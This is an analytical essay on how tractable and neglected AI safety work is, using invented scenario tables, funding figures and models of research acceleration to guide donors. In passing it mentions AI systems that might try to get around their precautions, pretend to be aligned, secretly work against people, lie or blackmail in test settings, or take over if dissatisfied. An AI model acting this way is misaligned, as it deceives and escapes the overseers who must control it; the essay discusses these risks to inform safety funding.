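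The author then looked at how far the other two engineering efforts had progressed after the same amount of work. Work on steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. Engineers had good safety valves and much of the theory by then, but at least three-quarters of the work was still to come. By 27,000 person-years, they were finished or nearly finished. Rocketry went from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years between 1945 and 1954, when the best American missile could fly 200 miles. Most informed people at the time would have said a Moon landing was decades away.

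The essay says that alignment seems less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point and more advanced than rocketry was, and that it will therefore probably take more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. The comparison with rocketry is the weaker of the two. One reason given for it is that stock market investors are betting on people building very capable AI and controlling it, whereas nobody was betting on Moon landings in 1954. But investors can pay a lot for AI shares without having thought about control at all.

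If solving the problem cost as much as the Apollo program, about $200 billion in today's money, the world could still afford it. AI safety funders, however, would need more than a century to spend that much at their 2026 rate.

Money would help much less if alignment resembled P vs. NP. According to the essay, that would be the case only if most current safety work won't carry over to superintelligence and the missing idea is so abstract that very few people are working on it. The author doubts both, because aviation and nuclear power became safe through many layers of precautions rather than one discovery. That is a reasonable default, but an AI might try to get around its precautions, which planes and reactors don't do.

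The author argues that simple motives can work on clever minds, including a superintelligence. Google, for example, uses money, interesting problems and comfortable offices to keep very clever engineers working. This is not very reassuring, because unlike Google's engineers, a superintelligence might be able to take over if it became dissatisfied. The author also admits that there is a dangerous gap between finding such an idea plausible and having tested it.

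### What does "10% done" mean?

The essay's guess is that alignment is about 10% done, or 20% excluding the slow, detailed work that AI systems might do under supervision. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, the total work done will be 2.5 times as large in five years, which the essay equates with 25% done. Growth of 50% a year would quadruple the total and bring alignment to about 40% done. The essay concludes that researchers will "very likely not" finish in time.

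This calculation gives every person-year the same value, so the next doubling is worth 10 percentage points. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of total person-years adds the same amount of progress. Going from 10 person-years to 10,000 takes ten doublings, so if that work has solved 10% of the problem, each doubling was worth 1 point. Five more years of 20% growth would then bring the total to about 11%, compared with 25% if every person-year had the same value.

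The author's guess fits a figure between these two. The author told a reader that the guess rests overwhelmingly on progress in the last five years or so. Growth of 20% a year gives about 1.3 doublings in five years. If between half and all of the 10 points came in that time, each doubling accounted for roughly 4 to 8 points.

But safety work did not produce all of that progress. In 2022, many people worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for a machine to follow. Large language models then learned a good deal about those values from ordinary text, mainly because companies were trying to build more capable models. The models may not act on those values, but specifying them is now less of a worry, and more safety funding would have made little difference to when that happened.

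The reader objected that researchers today get more done in a year than researchers did in the 1800s, because they have better tools and share results faster. The author answered that the 10% guess already reflects modern productivity. That answer works for the guess but not for the comparison with steam engines. If a modern person-year is worth three Victorian ones, alignment has already had the equivalent of about 30,000 Victorian person-years, and steam engines were reasonably safe after that much work. The objection therefore makes alignment look harder than the essay's comparison implies.

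### One number from three scenarios

A donor who is unsure which camp is right can give each scenario a probability, guess what doubling the effort would achieve in it, and add up the results, weighted by probability. The figures below are invented.

| How hard the problem is | Probability | Points a doubling adds to the chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
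| Middling | 40% | 15 | 6.0 |
| Very hard | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 100% | | 6.5 |

Doubling the effort on AI risk is less valuable if the problem is either easy or very hard. If it is easy, developers would probably succeed anyway, and if it is very hard, twice the current effort is still far too little. 80,000 Hours responds separately to the objections that companies might solve the problem by default and that it might be extremely difficult.

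The middling case supplies 92% of the total, so the total depends mostly on that case's probability and on the guess that its effect is 15 points. Moving half of that probability to either of the other cases cuts the total to about 3.6 or 3.7, and lowering the guess to 5 points cuts it to 2.5. Doubling the effect in the easy case, from 1 point to 2, raises the total by only 0.4.

To get a tractability figure from this, the donor also needs to know how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of failure without extra work is 3% in the easy case, 50% in the middling case and 99% in the very hard case. The overall chance of failure is then 41%. A gain of 6.5 percentage points removes 16% of that risk, which scores about 6.4 for solvability on 80,000 Hours' scale.

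People who agree about the overall risk can still disagree about tractability, as these versions of the example show:

| Easy / middling / very hard | Chance of failure | Gain from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 41% | 6.5 points |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 50% | 9.3 points |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 51% | 3.6 points |

The last two people both expect failure about half the time, but one should think doubling the effort is worth 2.6 times as much as the other does. Asking experts how much that would reduce the risk would therefore be more useful than asking only how large the risk is. Greenblatt's 7% comes closer to an answer than most estimates, but it combines the effects of research and international coordination, so a donor can't tell how much of the improvement extra research would bring.

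The best kind of work also depends on the probabilities. Suppose doubling the effort to slow AI development would add 1 point in the easy case, 4 in the middling case and 3 in the very hard case. With the original 40/40/20 split, it would add 2.6 points on average, compared with 6.5 for research. If the probabilities were instead 2% for the easy case, 8% for the middling case and 90% for the very hard case, slowing development would add 3.0 points and research only 1.7. MIRI once hoped for mathematical solutions and now puts more of its effort into arguing for a pause, which makes sense if its probabilities are close to the second set.

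The value of research also depends on how much time is left. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. If research funded today takes more than a year to produce results and is worthless in that third of cases, the 6.5 points fall to 4.3. A pause would restore some of the lost value, so research and a slowdown in development can make each other more useful.

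### Does the lack of a solution mean the problem is hard?

Researchers have worked on alignment for 25 years without solving it. In Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, failure so far can make the next doubling of resources look more promising. A model with three scenarios can give the same result.

Suppose the work so far had an 80% chance of producing a solution if the problem is easy, 10% if it is middling and none if it is very hard. Since no solution has appeared, the probabilities change from 40/40/20 to about 13/56/31. The next doubling is now worth 8.7 points instead of 6.5, because the problem is less likely to be one that would be solved without it. But if past work had a 60% chance in the middling case, the probabilities become about 18/36/45, and the next doubling is worth 5.9 points. A donor therefore has to estimate how likely earlier work was to succeed before deciding what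 its failure means.

Two commenters on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* disagreed about a similar case, in which a high-school student has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One thought the student probably still had more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, because they might find a trick. The other thought the chance could be lower if the student had already tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. After some wavering, the first commenter accepted that the chance could fall below 1% for some kinds of problem, but thought a whole academic field was less likely to get stuck than a lone student. A field can bring in new people and invent new tools, so 25 years without a solution is weaker evidence of a dead end than the student's 100 hours.

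All this assumes that researchers would recognise a solution if they had one. In alignment they might not, so the drop from 40% to 13% for the easy case in the example above is probably too large.

The problem also gets harder as models improve. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, written when GPT-4 was new, ranks scenarios by how advanced the methods would have to be. It placed models like GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, about the limit of the methods available at the time, and suggested that the next model might need level 5. On this view, success means keeping the methods ahead of the models, and the problem remains unsolved even if the field manages this every year.

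Redefining a problem can also hide progress. Another commenter on the tractability essay suspected that we tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved. Few people think of global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, even though more than 90% of people are not undernourished. Once a model can explain human values, people stop counting that as part of alignment. Such redefinition doesn't change the value of the next dollar if the donor redefines scale to match, but it makes a field's past record look worse than it was.

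Weak models may provide more informative failures. Lying and blackmail don't require superhuman ability, so researchers can train small models to do both and then test whether their methods detect this behavior. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts this as an answer to the argument that people will have only one chance to get alignment right. The answer is partial, because a method that catches a weak model lying may miss the lies of a more capable one.

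### One careless developer

Even a good method reduces the risk only where developers use it. If n developers each have an independent chance f of causing a disaster:

- chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With five developers and a 20% chance each, the total chance is 67%. If research halves each developer's chance, the total falls to 41%. That is a large improvement, though it reduces the total by less than half.

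Suppose one of the five is careless and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. The total chance of disaster is then 96%. Halving the chance for each of the four careful developers lowers the total only to 93%, while halving it for the careless one lowers the total to 77%. A cheap method that a reluctant company will adopt may therefore be worth more than a better one that only careful companies will pay for.

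But the disasters may not be independent. If all five developers copy the same training method, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the total stays close to 20%. A careful developer might also use its own AI to defend against a careless developer's AI. Partial progress matters more in both cases.

A careful developer's models can become as dangerous as a careless one's if they are stolen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that if leading labs slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the labs' work on algorithms. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they fix this, and admits that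 few people share his view.

Christiano expects the security fix to take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve. Few other parts of AI risk have an estimated completion time, so the tractability of security is easier to judge than that of superalignment.

Partial progress may also be worth a lot if it makes AI systems trustworthy enough to help with the remaining research. A system that is aligned well enough would try to improve its own alignment. But it is hard to tell when a system has reached that point, because one that hasn't might pretend that it has. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the goal of such a research programme as a reliable estimate of the chance that the next generation of AI agents is secretly working against people. The work behind that estimate is also hard to check, so a method that is almost good enough could be worth nothing, or could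 do harm by creating false confidence.

### Rating the parts, and pricing the whole

Researchers can rate parts of the problem without guessing how hard the whole is. In the series Pragmatic AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave research areas up to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Making models averse to gaining power got two dots for tractability. Hardly anyone had tried it, so plenty of easy work remained, but it depended on a less developed branch of machine learning. Using AI to do moral philosophy got one dot. All four of their alignment areas got three dots for both importance and neglectedness, so their ratings differed only in tractability.

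These ratings come with reasons that a specialist can dispute, which is an advantage over a single figure for all of AI risk. But they only cover current research areas, so if alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, they will miss it.

A full cost-effectiveness estimate still needs a figure for the whole problem. Manifund counts $3.5 billion of AI safety grants to date. If another $3.5 billion would add 6.5 percentage points to the chance of success, each $1 million would add about 0.002 points on average. If failure would kill all 8 billion people alive, $1 million would save about 150,000 lives in expectation, or roughly $7 per life.

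That figure is too good to take seriously, since 92% of it comes from an invented gain of 15 points. If every gain in the table were a thousand times smaller, the cost would be about $7,000 a life, which many donors would still accept. Whether the extra effort helps or harms matters more than the size of the gain. If doubling the effort lowered the chance of success by 2 points in the middling case, perhaps because better safety methods led companies to release dangerous systems sooner, the total would be −0.3 points, so the extra money would do harm on average.

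## How quickly do these judgements go out of date?

The neglectedness scores in 80,000 Hours' table follow a simple formula:

- neglectedness score = 12 − 2 × log10(annual spending ÷ $100,000)

AI Impacts' estimate of about $9 million for 2017 gives AI safety a neglectedness score of 8.1. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 gives a score of 5.5, and the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 gives a score of 4. If the scale and tractability of AI risk had stayed the same since 2017, an extra dollar would now do about a hundredth as much good as it did then. A donor still using the 2017 score might rank AI risk clearly ahead of a cause that is now level with it.

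The 2017 figure covers the whole field, while the later two cover only one funder's commitments. Manifund's totals for thirteen funders give scores of 4.5 for 2025 and 3.5 for 2026, so the whole field's score has probably fallen further, although some of the 2026 money is for later years.

Headcounts have changed more slowly. McAleese's figures of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 give scores of 6.8 and 5.9 respectively.

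Tractability has probably not stayed the same either. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out well. In their model, the chance of success depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They varied the funder's starting budget around their guess of $4 billion:

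| Starting budget | Modelled chance of success | Average gain per extra $100 million since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 4.4% | |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 1.3 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 0.6 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.1 points |

Between the first step and the last, budgets grow a hundredfold, but the value of extra money falls only about fourteenfold because each doubling achieves more. The inputs are guesses, and Cook and Corlouer encourage readers to enter their own. But if the chance of success depends on money in roughly this way, AI safety became more tractable as it became less neglected, and it is too pessimistic to say that extra money does "a hundredth as much good".

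### Past, present or future spending?

80,000 Hours scores annual spending, and Cotton-Barratt's kB/z uses all spending so far. For a problem with a deadline, total spending by the deadline would be a better measure than either. If other funders will pay for the easiest projects before the deadline anyway, a donor who funds one today frees those funders' money for something harder, so the donor's dollar adds to that final total.

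Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, models the value of extra work as proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work, past and future, done before the deadline. Nobody knows when the deadline is, so r varies between scenarios.

Suppose a solution will be needed either soon, after $3 billion of total spending, or much later, after $60 billion. An extra dollar counts 20 times as much in the early scenario. If that scenario has a 20% chance, its weight is 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late one, so it carries 83% of the total weight despite being less likely. With a 5% chance, the two scenarios would have about equal weight.

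Counting past work reduces the difference. Manifund has counted $3.5 billion in past grants. If the $3 billion and $60 billion are in addition to that, the totals are $6.5 billion and $63.5 billion, and the short scenario gets 71% of the weight. The right answer may be between 71% and 83%, because Cotton-Barratt counts work only to the extent that it is relevant, and some old research no longer is.

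In this model, the ITN framework already counts urgency as part of neglectedness, though people sometimes complain that it ignores urgency. If two dangers are equally large and one will probably arrive first, the earlier one gets more resources because fewer people will have had time to work on it. A donor who also adds a bonus for urgency counts it twice. 80,000 Hours' table has no such bonus. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future, and suggests considering where resources are heading.

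### How a 2015 estimate has aged

Cotton-Barratt also asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for real guesses. "Soon" meant that roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, and "later" meant in the 50 years after that. The comparison multiplies three ratios:

- value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work if soon ÷ if later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

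Multiplying the median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 makes work aimed at the soon scenario about 3.3 times as valuable. But the guesses varied so much that the product ranges from 0.12 using the lowest three to 153 using the highest three.

This calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows by attracting attention, so 1% more work now means 1% more at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, and an extra dollar's value depends on how much work people have already done. The median guess was that the later scenario had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

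So a donor paying for an experiment should look mainly at the total expected by the deadline, while a donor trying to start a new field should look at the total so far. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

The first ratio is out of date. Odds of 0.22 mean an 18% chance that AI arrives by 2035, assuming that it arrives by 2085. Christiano now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. A person who put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 80% would have odds of 4. With the other guesses unchanged, work on the soon scenario would be 60 times as valuable as work on the later one in the first model, and 12 times as valuable in the second. The two models would no longer give different answers about which scenario deserves more work, even with the same spending figures.

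A short deadline can also leave too little time for any amount of work to succeed. A funder might then do better to save money in case AI arrives later. Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally the best plan for someone who expects AGI soon. For it to be best, the chance of success must be low in the near term and funders must be able to reach a steep improvement within a few decades, among other conditions.

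### Money that hasn't arrived yet

The expected wave of AI philanthropy is now closer. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would equal about a third of all the grants Manifund has counted since 2003.

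Even before anyone spends this money, it affects the value of a gift. Suppose the deadline is five years away and people have spent $3.5 billion so far. If they spend another $2 billion a year, the total will be $13.5 billion. If they spend $10 billion a year, it will be $53.5 billion, and a dollar given today will count about a quarter as much as in the first case. A score based on 2026 spending would be the same in both cases.

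That calculation treats a dollar in 2026 as worth the same as one in 2029. Coefficient Giving thinks money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. It is also increasing its grants now so that later donors will have strong organisations to fund. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, is also preparing for these later donations. According to Pollard, it has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and is building a supply chain for the phones its recipients will need.

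Suppose a $1 million gift now builds an organisation that lets later donors use $20 million 10% more effectively, which is equivalent to giving them another $2 million. If the gift achieves nothing else, it beats adding $1 million to the later total only if the $20 million is more than 50% likely to arrive. A donor who expects a lot of future money should therefore shift some funding from work that anyone could fund in 2029 to whatever that later work will depend on.

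The money may also come late or not at all. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the share price may fall before then. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Funding forecasts can also fail quickly. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer's report named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders in effective altruism. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, collapsed the next month.

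Funders who expect AGI sooner have reason to spend their money faster. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, and recommended at least 5%. Assuming that making AGI safe is hard, they recommended about 35% a year if AGI was likely by about 2030, and around 6.5% if it was likely only by about 2050.

Someone deciding whether to train first or start work immediately faces a similar choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI advances too far for the person's work to help. Someone who trains for three years then has only a 51% chance of starting in time, so the training has to roughly double their yearly output to be worth it. If the chance were 5% a year, the training would need to raise their output by only 17%.

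### When models do much of the research

Headcount was a fair measure of effort when people did nearly all the research, but AI agents now do a growing share of it. METR measures agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

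At a 50% success rate, the time an agent saves depends on how long its answers take to check. Suppose a task takes a person 24 hours, and checking an agent's answer takes one hour. The agent needs two attempts on average, so the person spends an average of two hours checking instead of 24 hours doing the task. If the only way to check an answer is to redo the work, the person saves no time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes, among other measures, tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree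 of automation. By August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work entirely by itself.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. So the 26% doesn't mean that research effort rose by a quarter. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks, and agents take on 35 small extra ones that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, but people still do all 100 original ones.

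Effort also depends on computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

- speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In this model, five times as much labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast if the computing power for experiments stays the same. If 600 safety researchers each had agents doing the work of four more people, the headcount would still be 600 and the labour would be equivalent to 3,000 people, but effort would have grown 2.4-fold. The headcount would miss this growth, and the labour figure would overstate it. Someone giving the same $1 million might also achieve more by funding computing power than by funding salaries.

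*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses whether human safety research is worth doing now if AI agents will do most of it later. Suppose people do 20,000 person-years of safety research, and AI systems later do the equivalent of 980,000. If the two add up, 1% more human work raises the total by 0.02%. If human work multiplies what the AI systems achieve, the same increase raises the total by 1%, which is 50 times as much.

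Some work clearly only adds to the total, such as a routine experiment that an agent could repeat in an afternoon in 2028. But a good test for a failure can multiply later work, because agents can then try many methods against it, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This is another reason to fund what later research will need.

### Does safety or capabilities work gain more?

The best evidence on acceleration concerns capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range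 of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have increased its computing power to make use of the extra labour.

Safety depends mainly on how much safety work people and agents can finish before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose researchers expected to have eight years, but capabilities research then doubles in speed, leaving them four. If agents make safety research 1.3 times as fast, those four years yield as much work as 5.2 years at the old pace, or 65% of what the researchers had planned. Under Cotton-Barratt's 1/r rule, each extra unit of safety work is then about 1.5 times as valuable, even though the chance of success has fallen.

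The 1.3 figure is invented, and safety research might gain more than capabilities research. According to IT之家, Anthropic says safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models. If the exponents for safety research were 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing power, ten times as much labour would make it 6.3 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times under Greenblatt's exponents.

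But that works only if agents can do safety research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is an important part of safety research, whereas capabilities researchers more often work on improving a score.

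Resources also favour capabilities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the 6% share for a single week, and Anthropic warns that it isn't a direct measure of its safety effort. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought capabilities staff were growing by 30–40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety staff. If safety staff grew by 21% a year and capabilities staff by 35%, after five years there would be 2.6 times as many safety staff and 4.5 times as many capabilities staff.

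For now, capabilities research probably gains more from AI agents than safety research does. That could change if models improve at judgement, or if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research first. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but still finds it plausible that a lack of computing power will slow progress later.

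### More to test, less time to test it

Better models make some safety research possible for the first time. When agents failed within an hour, nobody could study how they behave on the second day of a difficult task. Better models also make it affordable for a small group to do jobs such as reading millions of transcripts. Doubling the effort may therefore solve more of the problem than it would have two years earlier.

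A nearer deadline has the opposite effect. Suppose a research programme takes three years, and the chance that the deadline passes is the same every year. If there is a 50% chance that the deadline passes within ten years, the programme has an 81% chance of finishing in time. If there is a 50% chance that it passes within three years, the programme's chance of finishing in time falls to 50%. If agents then cut the programme to 18 months, that chance rises to 71%. A nearer deadline does the most harm to long programmes that agents can't speed up.

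Coefficient Giving has set up a team to work out what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years. Its other AI teams still plan for both short and long timelines. This division of work avoids using a single tractability score for both a quick security fix and a ten-year theory programme.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, old research can also lose value as AI methods change, and influence over one developer is worth less if another is more likely to build AGI first. If research loses 20% of its relevance every year, $1 billion of work counts as only about $330 million after five years. The field then has less to build on, but it is also more neglected than one would judge from its total spending.

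### When to redo an estimate

The inputs change at very different speeds, so they need updating at different intervals. A roughly 3.2-fold change is equivalent to one point on 80,000 Hours' scale:

| Input | Recent growth | Time to change 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff (McAleese) | 21% a year | 6 years |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments, 2024–2026 | 2.4-fold a year | 15 months |
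| Length of task agents can complete (METR) | tenfold a year | 6 months |

A headcount from 2024 may still be usable, but a claim from 2024 about what agents can't do is probably worthless. Forecasts of headcount have also held up better than forecasts of capabilities. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical safety staff in 2025, and his later count was 604. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits software engineering predictions made on 14 January for the whole of 2026, which already seemed much too conservative the following month. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

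An estimate should include the period it covers as well as its publication date. "AI safety received $1 billion in 2026" could mean money promised, paid or spent, and only the amount spent shows how much work people did that year. The estimate should also include the expected total before the deadline, with separate figures for short and long timelines. Readers who later change their minds about timelines can then reweight those figures without starting again.

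The main events that justify an immediate update are a large funder entering or leaving the field, a big change in expected timelines, and a new model that can do research its predecessor couldn't. Other changes can wait for a yearly check. If the new figures wouldn't change where a donor gives or what a worker does, there is little reason to refine them further.

The measure can also go out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. When a method changes, the figures for earlier years need revising too. Anyone who compared McAleese's original figure for 2016 with his new one for 2025 would mistake some of his later corrections for growth.

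## Can ratings of a new problem be trusted, and what could replace them?

A donor with up-to-date figures can still rank problems badly. The ITN framework has critics among both its users and people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated. Some of its faults are easy to correct, but others would affect any method of comparing AI risk with a better-understood problem.

### One fact, three scores

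Neglect can raise a problem's scores for scale and solvability as well as neglectedness. Suppose one part of AI risk receives $10 million a year and an otherwise identical part receives $100 million. The first scores 2 points more for neglectedness. A rater may then add 2 points for solvability, because nobody has tried the obvious approaches, and 1 for scale, because the danger is still so serious. The total gap is then 5 points, a factor of about 300, although the two parts differ only by a factor of 10 in funding.

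The usual remedy is to ask how serious each problem would be if nobody worked on it, and how solvable it is compared with equally neglected problems. If returns are logarithmic, the formal definitions already include most of this adjustment, because the neglectedness score reflects the easy work still undone.

Raters can also use the wrong kind of scale. When GiveDirectly was still testing cash transfers, a success could have helped everyone in extreme poverty, so the right measure of scale was how many people that was. Now that much of that research has been done, an extra donation mostly helps the people who receive the cash, so the right measure is how poor they are. Similarly, a new way to detect deception could help every AI developer, but running an existing test for one more company reduces only that company's share of the risk.

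### Parts of the problem that nobody can reach

Defining a problem more broadly can raise its rating without making the money do any more good. Suppose a charity vaccinates 100 people, and a rater redefines the problem to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone. Scale rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. If the rater then assumes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100, the broader problem looks at least ten times better, even though the money still vaccinates the same 100 people.

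This can happen by accident with AI. "Making the arrival of advanced AI go well" might include dividing the resources of other galaxies fairly. The stakes of that division are immense and almost nobody works on it, but perhaps nobody alive today can influence it.

A rater can correct for this by counting only the part of the problem that the available methods could solve with unlimited money. If alignment research could remove at most 40% of AI risk, because some developers would ignore it, its scale score falls by only 0.8 points. The correction for other galaxies could be enormous, so the criticism weakens the case for grand visions of the future much more than the case for ordinary AI safety work.

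A broad definition is sometimes right, because one piece of work can help with several sub-problems. Better security at an AI company, for example, makes both theft and escape harder.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Even an unbiased rater will tend to overrate the problem they rank first, because overestimating a problem makes it more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

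Suppose ten problems are equally good uses of money, and the rater's errors in each of the three factors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3. The combined error then has a standard deviation of a factor of about 7, so the top-rated problem will typically look about 20 times better than it is.

That is 2.7 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. The top and bottom problems on the list would differ by an average of 5.3 points, which is above the organisation's 4-point threshold for a confident comparison, even though all ten problems are equally good.

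The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average overestimate at about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about two for 30 options. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper.

Unequal uncertainty is a more serious problem for AI risk. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 15 well-measured charities and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative charities were four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and wrong-way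 reductions* worries that comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers have the same problem.

Smith and Winkler's correction pulls each estimate towards a prior guess, and pulls harder when the errors are large:

- adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess
- α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

The same formula works on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the true values of causes have a spread of one order of magnitude, and the prior guess for any cause is the average. If the error in each factor for AI risk is also one order of magnitude, α is 0.25. A donor who sees AI risk rated 100 times better than average should then expect it to be about 3.2 times better. For a cause with errors half as large, α is 0.57. If that cause is rated only 10 times better than average, the donor should expect it to be about 3.7 times better, and so rank it above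 AI risk.

The correction never lowers a highly rated cause below the average, so AI risk would still be a good choice in this example, though not the best one. But nobody knows the two spreads, and titotal points out that a careless correction adds new errors. For example, the formula overcorrects if estimates for different causes share the same mistakes.

GiveWell relies on close scrutiny and specific discounts rather than a general correction. It multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment. For AI catastrophe, there is no experimental result to discount in this way. A commenter on the EA Forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* suggests "cluster thinking" instead, which limits how much any one uncertain argument can count. An uncertain argument that a cause is 100,000 times better then gets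 no more weight than one that it is 10 times better. This protects against wild errors, but it would also make a donor underreact if the larger number were right.

Going by instinct doesn't avoid the problem. Instincts have errors too, and nobody can inspect them.

### Work that may backfire

Negative numbers don't have logarithms, so 80,000 Hours' scores have no way to show that a piece of work does more harm than good.

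This matters for policy, as the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). Tighter American and European rules might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards, a problem he calls "sign uncertainty". In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so each unit costs $25,000 on average. If the grant also had a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit would fall from 40 units to 10, and the cost would rise to $100,000 a unit.

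Muehlhauser's answer was to fund research into which goals would help, along with training and advice for people in government. By 2023 he had become more confident, and *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* lists goals he tentatively thought would improve the odds. Study can therefore reduce some of the uncertainty, though the gains may not last. His EA Forum posts in *lukeprog's quick takes* count companies' safety policies and chip export controls as concrete progress. Since then, Anthropic has dropped its unilateral pause commitments and the Trump administration has weakened export controls.

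Technical safety work can backfire too, if it makes AI products more useful or improves a risky company's reputation. The second worry motivated *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories include people who want to build AI as fast as possible, so they don't all share one view of AI risk. But Geoffrey Irving, whose organisation is funded by Coefficient Giving, also signed. So some of the people donors fund to reduce AI risk think the best-known safety-minded company is increasing it.

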